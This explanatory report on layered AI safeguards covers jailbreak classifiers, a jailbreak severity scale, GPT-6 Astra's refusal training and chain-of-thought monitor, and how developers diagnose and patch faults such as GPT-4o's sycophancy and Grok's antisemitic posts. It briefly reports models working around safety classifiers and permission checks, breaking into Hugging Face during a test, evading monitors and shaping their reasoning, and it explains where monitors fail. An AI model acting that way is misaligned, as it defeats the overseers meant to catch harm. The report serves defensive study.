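Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

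The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The classifiers are not supposed to block debugging at all, because it is in the benign category. If Anthropic's tests of the other models are right, the company inconvenienced programmers to close a gap that helped attackers very little. But the repair got the model back into service, and a technique that starts with a minor bypass might lead to a more serious one.

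### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon finding was an emergency. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

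The score comes from four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | One technique that works on many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | A single prompt that works on the first or second try |
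| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak could give an expert hacker valuable help but take months of careful prompting to reproduce.

Adding up the four scores gives a provisional level. Anthropic can raise this level but not lower it, which makes it harder for a company to understate a problem in its own model. It can raise the level if, for instance, the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or no repair is possible soon. If capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how easy or public the technique is.

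Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that made a model discover it just before then would have scored well above zero, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 now, because every vulnerability scanner can find the flaw.

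By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably be rated CJS-0 if the other models could do everything that Fable 5 did. But somebody has to compare the models before the finding can be rated, and the government issued its order within three days of the launch. The scale could have helped the government decide to lift the controls sooner. It would have prevented them only if the government had been willing to wait for the tests and trust whoever ran them.

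For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to a power grid, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It also planned to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it opened a program for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks.

### Narrower blocks on biology, and Fable 5.1

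Anthropic's biology classifiers had previously covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic extended them to most of biology and chemistry because its tests suggested that the model could help experts as well as novices. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked with a specialist in language models to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. With only six teams, the result could easily be partly luck, but it suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise.

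The broad block was a temporary measure. On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and produced new training data from the revised rules. Doctors could then get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, which by then was Opus 5.

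The 85% reduction is large, but it measures only how often the classifier intervenes. Moving the threshold could produce the same figure while letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic reported that the retrained classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate. The detailed changes to the rules suggest that much of the improvement came from the classifier distinguishing better between requests.

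Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with the same biology safeguards but modified cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that any user can now look for vulnerabilities in source code, but that Anthropic widened the safety margin around other security work because the new model is a more capable hacker. Anthropic expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch, but more than Opus 5 produces. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

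Large businesses can also use Mythos 5.1, the unrestricted version for vetted customers, without prompting it directly. It runs inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Limiting the product to this defensive task prevents some of the misuse that a classifier would otherwise have to block.

The classifiers may matter more for this generation than for the last. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, and making such a claim falsely is one of the simplest ways to pass off an attack as a penetration test. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, though these and similar incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

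### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. That version lacked some protections, so the testers asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

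OpenAI designed the safeguards to address the possibility that a malicious user would direct Astra to attack something, or that Astra would do so on its own initiative while working for an honest user. The second danger had become much more concrete in July, when the company's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had removed the safeguards used on its public products at the time for that test, and believes they would have prevented the incident.

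**Refusal training.** OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers that search for jailbreaks, then tested the model alone, without classifiers. The table shows how often three models refused to give unsafe help when faced with a fixed set of jailbreaks:

| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
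| Biology, severe risk | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe risk | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers had designed these prompts to defeat the earlier models. Still, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognize one attacker's style. Astra was weakest on cybersecurity, where about one jailbreak in twelve succeeded.

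The stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for higher-risk accounts rules out most of the dual-use security help that Astra normally gives.

**Misuse monitors.** OpenAI kept its two-stage screening, which first identifies the topic and then judges the answer. For higher-risk uses, it also kept a system introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which classifiers read the model's activations. If the classifiers detect signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to block it. If the alarm was false, the answer resumes after a short delay.

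Another system monitors Astra for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission or deleting something the user wanted to keep. The monitor reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning Astra writes before and between actions. When the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the task. In some products, the user can read an explanation and decide whether to resume.

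The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. Coverage also depends on how an operator connects to Astra. One older interface has no such monitoring. Some requests through the newer interface arrive separately, with nothing to link them into a single task, and for those the system can raise an alert but can't pause the task.

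A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is informative, and it has become less certain that it is. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something unrelated to the question. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. When told to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. In one test with a planted security hole, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every case in which the model exploited it. OpenAI had seen no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

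**Restricted access.** OpenAI initially kept advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers, with wider access to follow through its Daybreak program. It measured how much Astra would do under the standard safeguards and under the looser Daybreak Blue settings:

| Type of work | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue settings |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
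| Simulated attacks to test defenses | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Under the Blue settings, Astra's completion rates for finding, analyzing and repairing flaws reached 100%. On a separate test of advanced and largely unrestricted cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even with those settings. The model's skill is the same in every column, so the differences between columns come almost entirely from the safeguards.

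OpenAI tested these layers together as well as separately. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of A100-class chip time just to run the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked their attempts, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

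SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that had tested gpt-oss, also tested a version of Astra with safeguards. The system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from about 1%. This increase in wrongful refusals was much larger than the one OpenAI found when it tested the model alone.

### Where the two designs differ

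Both companies combine trained refusals, activation classifiers, a second, more thorough classifier, account reviews and trusted access. They differ most in how much they rely on each layer.

| | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis against cyber misuse | Classifiers with a wide safety margin | Jailbreak-resistant refusals, backed by classifiers |
| What the first screening stage looks for | Suspicious activity | Any content on a covered topic |
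| What happens to a flagged request | A weaker model answers in the apps; direct connections block it by default | The system blocks the answer |
| How vetted users get more | A separate version, Mythos | Looser settings through Daybreak |

Anthropic's approach let it release a powerful model quickly and later adjust what it blocked. It could retrain a classifier in weeks without changing the model, as it did after the Amazon report and again for biology. But Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so anyone who gets past the classifiers may gain access to much of the unrestricted model's skill. OpenAI relied more on the model itself, so an attacker who defeats the classifiers still faces a model that refuses most jailbreaks. However, retraining a model's refusals affects every product built on it, and a mistake is harder to confine to one subject.

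The published test results can't show which system is harder to break. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of tasks against Fable 5 with its classifiers running, while 8.5% of cyber jailbreaks worked on Astra without classifiers. The tests also used different tasks, attackers and definitions of success.

OpenAI also gives more weight to the model's own mistakes. It monitors Astra's actions in most customers' agent tasks, which it says takes significant computing power. Anthropic acknowledged in the Fable 5 system card that it was much less able to monitor its models at other organizations than internally, and expected those organizations to notice most steps toward serious harm. Fable's classifiers can stop a user who asks for an attack, but they don't replace monitoring for agents that go beyond what an innocent request called for.

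If OpenAI's monitor ends an agent's task, the user may have to start again, and some tasks can't resume at all, while Fable's fallback can keep the work going with a less capable model. The fallback model is therefore part of the defense, so each more capable Opus model that takes over the role needs stronger safeguards of its own.

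## When a model misbehaves, which layer should be changed?

Anthropic dealt with Fable 5's problems by retraining its classifiers, because the classifiers were making the mistakes. Screening prompts does little to help when a model gives bad answers to harmless questions, so the developer has to edit the system prompt, train the model further or go back to an older version. Even when the problem comes from training, companies often start with the system prompt because they can change it within hours.

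### How the four layers compare

The table applies to models that customers reach through the developer's servers. The times are rough and don't include the time needed to find the cause.

| | Usage policy | Fine-tuning | System prompt | Prompt screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to change | Weeks or months | Days to months; about a day to restore an old version | Minutes to hours | Minutes for a threshold, weeks to retrain a classifier |
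| Precision | Can describe any use, but people have to interpret it | Hard to confine to one subject | Can target one narrow behavior, but the model may not comply | Good for a type of request, poor for subtle faults of tone |
| Ease of reversal | Easy to rewrite | Easy only if the old model is still available | Delete the line | Reset the threshold or switch the classifier off |
| Side effects | Customers lose permitted uses | May change unrelated behavior or weaken refusals | May worsen other answers | False positives and some delay |
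| Visibility to users | Public | Users see only that answers have changed | Usually hidden, but may leak | Obvious when it blocks, hidden when it only flags |
| Resistance to determined misuse | Low, though bans slow attackers down | Moderate to high, unless the attacker can train the model | Low | High at its best, but only for the subjects it covers |
| Use by an operator without the weights | Can set rules for its own users | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one | Yes | Can add its own checks, but not change the developer's |

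The system prompt is the quickest layer to change and one of the easiest for an attacker to get around. Changing it is therefore a much better fix for an urgent fault in ordinary use than for a jailbreak that someone is exploiting. In practice, most operators choose between changing the system prompt and changing their own screening.

### GPT-4o and the weekend of flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, about two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, which was a partial fix. On Monday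 it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours and completed the fix about four days after the release.

OpenAI traced the fault mainly to fine-tuning. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

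The system prompt may have made things worse. Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin, who said the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since "found an antidote". The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. That instruction might do little harm in one model but a lot in a model that training had already made too eager to please. But the prompt can't have been the whole problem, or OpenAI would have had little reason to replace the model the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes plans for lasting changes to both training and system prompts.

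Restoring an old model is the fastest way to undo training, but it also undoes any improvements from the same update, which in this case included work on memory and fresher data. Usage policies and prompt screening couldn't have helped, since users hadn't broken any rules and there was no reason to block their prompts.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's incidents in 2025 began with the instructions. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, Musk's social network, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The bot then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The problem lasted only a few hours, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports. The prompt was at fault, so xAI presumably only had to restore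 the earlier text.

A lasting fix required better control over who could edit the prompt. The person who made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. xAI added checks on edits, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and began publishing its prompts.

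These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to another part of the software brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. xAI then removed the old code. A review of prompt edits could easily miss a change like this, because nobody had edited the prompt itself.

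xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behavior changes. A post from the Grok account, quoted by Willison (2025), blamed three lines. One told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. None of them asked for hate speech. But if a thread already contained some, matching its tone meant producing more.

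Others blamed different layers. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to an instruction that xAI had added to its published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk blamed the underlying model. He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). These explanations could all be partly right. The instructions may have triggered the posts, but the model must have learned such material somewhere, and deleting a few lines from the prompt didn't remove it from the model.

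A week after the posts, Willison (2025) relayed xAI's account of two more faults, this time in the new Grok 4. When a user asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked what it thought, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk. xAI changed the prompts again. A prompt change can stop a model from searching in response to particular questions, but other searches can still find the meme online.

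### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

A much less harmful fault took OpenAI far longer to fix. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI investigated but didn't find the cause until after GPT-5.4, several months later.

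The strongest clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned them about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, but that explained only part of the effect. OpenAI had also used a reward during training to encourage the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward favored answers that mentioned the creatures.

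OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt. Some of the model's answers then went into the supervised fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. A developer therefore can't assume that behavior it rewards under one system prompt will appear only under that prompt.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI patched GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, by adding an instruction to the system prompt. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* lists the forbidden creatures, which include raccoons and pigeons. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. Removing a rule about goblins is harmless, but a safety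 rule that users can delete from their own computers offers very little protection.

### Finding the layer at fault

A developer can often find the cause by testing the old and new versions of two layers in every combination. Suppose a company has changed both its model and its system prompt, and then measures how often the answers are flattering. These results are made up:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
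|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 8% |
| New model | 20% | 45% |

The new prompt alone adds 3 percentage points to the rate and the new model alone adds 15, but together they add 40. The remaining 22 points come from the combination. Restoring the old prompt would cut the rate from 45% to 20% within minutes, so it is a good first fix. Restoring the old model would cut it to 8%, but would take longer.

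The company also has to check that a patch doesn't damage anything else. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic tried to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy in Claude Code, its coding agent. On April 16, 2026, it added a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests while removing individual lines from the prompt, and one test showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

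Two other faults had made the diagnosis harder. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, and a bug was deleting the model's earlier reasoning during some sessions. Neither was in any of the four layers. The three faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and releases changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

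### Moving a rule from the prompt into the weights

If a patch in the system prompt works, the developer may want to make it permanent. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it isn't. This removes the need to process the prompt with every request and leaves no text for users to extract.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use two copies of a model, or a larger model and a smaller one. The teacher sees the system prompt and the student doesn't. The student writes an answer, and the method compares the two models' probabilities for each next token. The loss for one token is

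L = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

where p(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v, q(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to it, and the sum covers the possible next tokens. The method averages this over the answer and adjusts only the student.

Suppose the prompt tells the model not to recommend doses, and a user asks how many tablets to take. The student starts its answer with "Take" 80% of the time and "Ask" 20% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities are 10% and 90%. The loss is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln 0.222 = 1.36. If training changes the student's probabilities to 15% and 85%, the loss falls to about 0.01.

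Older versions of context distillation train the student on the teacher's answers. Ye and colleagues use the student's own answers, so the student gets corrections for the mistakes it makes. On medical multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4% without a system prompt and 72.2% with one. After distillation, it scored 76.7% without the prompt. Practice on similar questions during training may explain why the distilled model did better than the prompted one.

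A rule in the weights is harder to withdraw than a line in a prompt, which the developer can delete. The developer has to restore an older model, train the behavior away or write a new instruction that works against the training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment has the same drawback, because it also generates answers with the rules in the prompt, then removes the rules and trains on the answers. Distillation therefore suits a rule that the developer expects to keep and wants in every product. A rule that changes often or differs between customers belongs in the prompt.

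The old prompt can also cause trouble if someone puts it back. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested this in 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and overturned many answers that had been correct without it. Their results for Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions were among the clearest:

| | Accuracy without the prompt | Accuracy with the prompt |
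|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| After ordinary distillation | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| After distillation with an added consistency term | 74.7% | 75.3% |

Ordinary distillation trains the model only on inputs without the prompt, so nothing controls what it does when the prompt is present. The added term penalizes differences between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and reduced the number of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

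They also found that distilling a medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B made the model much worse at recognizing harmful content, a separate task. The consistency term prevented much of this loss. A developer that moves a rule from the prompt into the weights therefore needs to retest unrelated safety behavior and run its tests with and without the old prompt.

### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

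Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals. An operator can reduce this risk with a safety prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful answers. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that adding the prompt only when the model goes into use works better than also including it during fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned models on harmless data and then sent them 400 directly harmful requests. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the highest score for harm:

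| Model and fine-tuning data | No safety prompt at either stage | Safety prompt at both stages | Safety prompt only in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, school mathematics | 11.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school mathematics | 22.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, medical conversations | 3.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, general instructions | 36.25% | 21.50% | 2.50% |

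In three of the four cases, using the safety prompt at both stages was worse than never using it. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer every question that arrives in a certain format. If that format includes the safety prompt, the model learns to give a direct answer after reading it, and the prompt loses its effect. Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand the mechanism. Fine-tuning with one safety prompt and then switching to another did not solve the problem.

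The mismatch slightly reduced Llama's accuracy on the mathematics questions, to 30.0% from 33.5% when the prompt was present at both stages. It caused no measurable loss on the medical data.

Adding 2,483 safety examples to the mathematics data reduced harmful answers to direct requests to a few percent or less, whichever prompts the researchers used, but the examples gave less protection against unfamiliar requests. The researchers tested this with 100 GPT-4-generated prompts that began like a mathematics problem and ended with a harmful request. With the safety examples included, 12% of these requests succeeded when the system prompt was present during both fine-tuning and use, compared with 4% when it was present only during use.

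These models date from 2023, and current ones may respond differently. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the method among the defenses against fine-tuning damage, along with a related method called BackdoorAlign. In BackdoorAlign, the company running the fine-tuning adds as few as 11 safety examples that start with a secret string of 150 random tokens. It then puts the same string before every user's prompt to trigger the safe behavior the model learned from those examples.

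Lyu and colleagues found that adding a safety prompt after training helped, while Wang and colleagues found that adding a prompt often did harm. The first study measured refusals and the second measured accuracy. Only Wang and colleagues had trained their models to do without the prompt. In both cases, an operator can't predict a prompt's effect on a fine-tuned model from its effect on the original.

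### Retraining the model can break a probe

Fine-tuning can also interfere with screening. It changes the activations that a linear probe reads, but the probe's own weights stay the same.

Suppose again that a probe reads two activations, with weights of −1 and 1.5 and a constant of −1. A harmful prompt with activations of 0.5 and 2.0 scores 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. If fine-tuning changes the activations for the same prompt to 1.0 and 1.2, the score becomes −1.0 + 1.8 − 1 = −0.2, or 45%. With a threshold of 50%, the probe now misses the prompt, although neither the prompt nor the probe has changed.

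There is indirect evidence that this could happen in practice. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, cites work on an activation pattern associated with refusal, which ordinary fine-tuning degrades as the model becomes less safe. A probe for harmful content may rely on other patterns, so it could hold up better or worse. After any retraining of the model, the developer should test the probe on labeled examples and, if the scores have shifted, reset its threshold or retrain it.

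A separate classifier that reads only text doesn't depend on the main model's activations, so it is a useful backup while the developer checks the probe. However, an output classifier may still do worse if the new model writes in a different style.

### An operator's medical chatbot starts giving doses

Suppose an operator runs a chatbot that explains medicines to patients. The operator uses another company's model and has no access to the weights. The system prompt tells the model to describe medicines in general terms and leave doses to a pharmacist. A parent reports that the chatbot told them how much of a painkiller to give a toddler.

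For a first patch, the operator checks what has changed recently. If it has just moved to a new version of the model and the old one is still available, it can switch back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Before switching, it should run the parent's question and a few dozen similar ones on the old version, because the old version may have the same fault.

If going back isn't possible or doesn't help, the operator can add a more specific instruction to the system prompt. The instruction should tell the model to explain how to read the label and refer the user to a pharmacist, but not to state or calculate a dose for anyone. It should also tell the model to send anyone who may have taken too much to emergency services or a poison center, because with only a ban on giving doses, the model might refuse to discuss an overdose at all.

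The operator should back up the instruction with another safeguard, such as a text pattern that holds back any answer containing a number followed by "mg", "ml" or "tablets" and instead shows a fixed message with the same emergency advice. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about doses a day, and the model currently gives a dose in 400 of its answers. If the new instruction cuts this to 30 and the pattern catches 90% of those, three answers a day would still give users a dose. The real number could be higher, because the pattern would miss doses such as "half a spoonful". The pattern would also block a harmless explanation of what "500 mg" on a box means, but that is acceptable for a few days.

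The lasting fix depends on the cause. If the operator fine-tuned the model through the developer's service, the operator should check its training data first. Transcripts of doctors answering patients, for example, may contain many drug doses. The operator can rewrite those answers, add harmless questions about labels with helpful answers, and fine-tune again, starting from the original model. Following Lyu and colleagues, it would leave the safety prompt out of this training and restore it afterwards.

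If the fault came with the developer's new model, the operator can report it but can't fix it. Anthropic says its safeguards team works with its fine-tuning teams on such problems, and that this work may lead to new reward models or changes to system prompts. Those changes are unlikely to arrive on the operator's schedule, so in the meantime the operator can replace the crude text pattern with a classifier that recognizes questions about doses. The software can then add the detailed instruction only to those conversations, which keeps the standing system prompt short.

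The operator may also decide that its rule is wrong. If most of its users turn out to be nurses, refusing to give doses makes the product much less useful. The operator could then provide doses listed in an approved reference work, but it would have to comply with the developer's usage policy, which may require a qualified professional to review the advice.

To check the fix, the operator needs questions that ask for doses in different ways, including in other languages and late in long conversations. It also needs harmless questions that mention numbers and units, and some about overdoses, to make sure the fix hasn't made the chatbot useless or dangerous in another way. It should test the instruction and the output check separately and then together, to see how much each one contributes and whether the system depends entirely on one of them.

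If the fix involved fine-tuning, the operator should also retest ordinary refusals and repeat the training a few times with small variations. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety results varied surprisingly even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup, so one good result could be luck (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). The operator should also test the retrained model with and without the temporary instruction, since it may do better or worse once the instruction is removed.

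The number of test questions needed depends on how many doses a day the operator can tolerate. If the model gives no doses in response to 300 questions, its failure rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean nearly ten doses a day. To be 95% confident that the model will give fewer than one a day, the operator needs about 3,000 questions without a failure.
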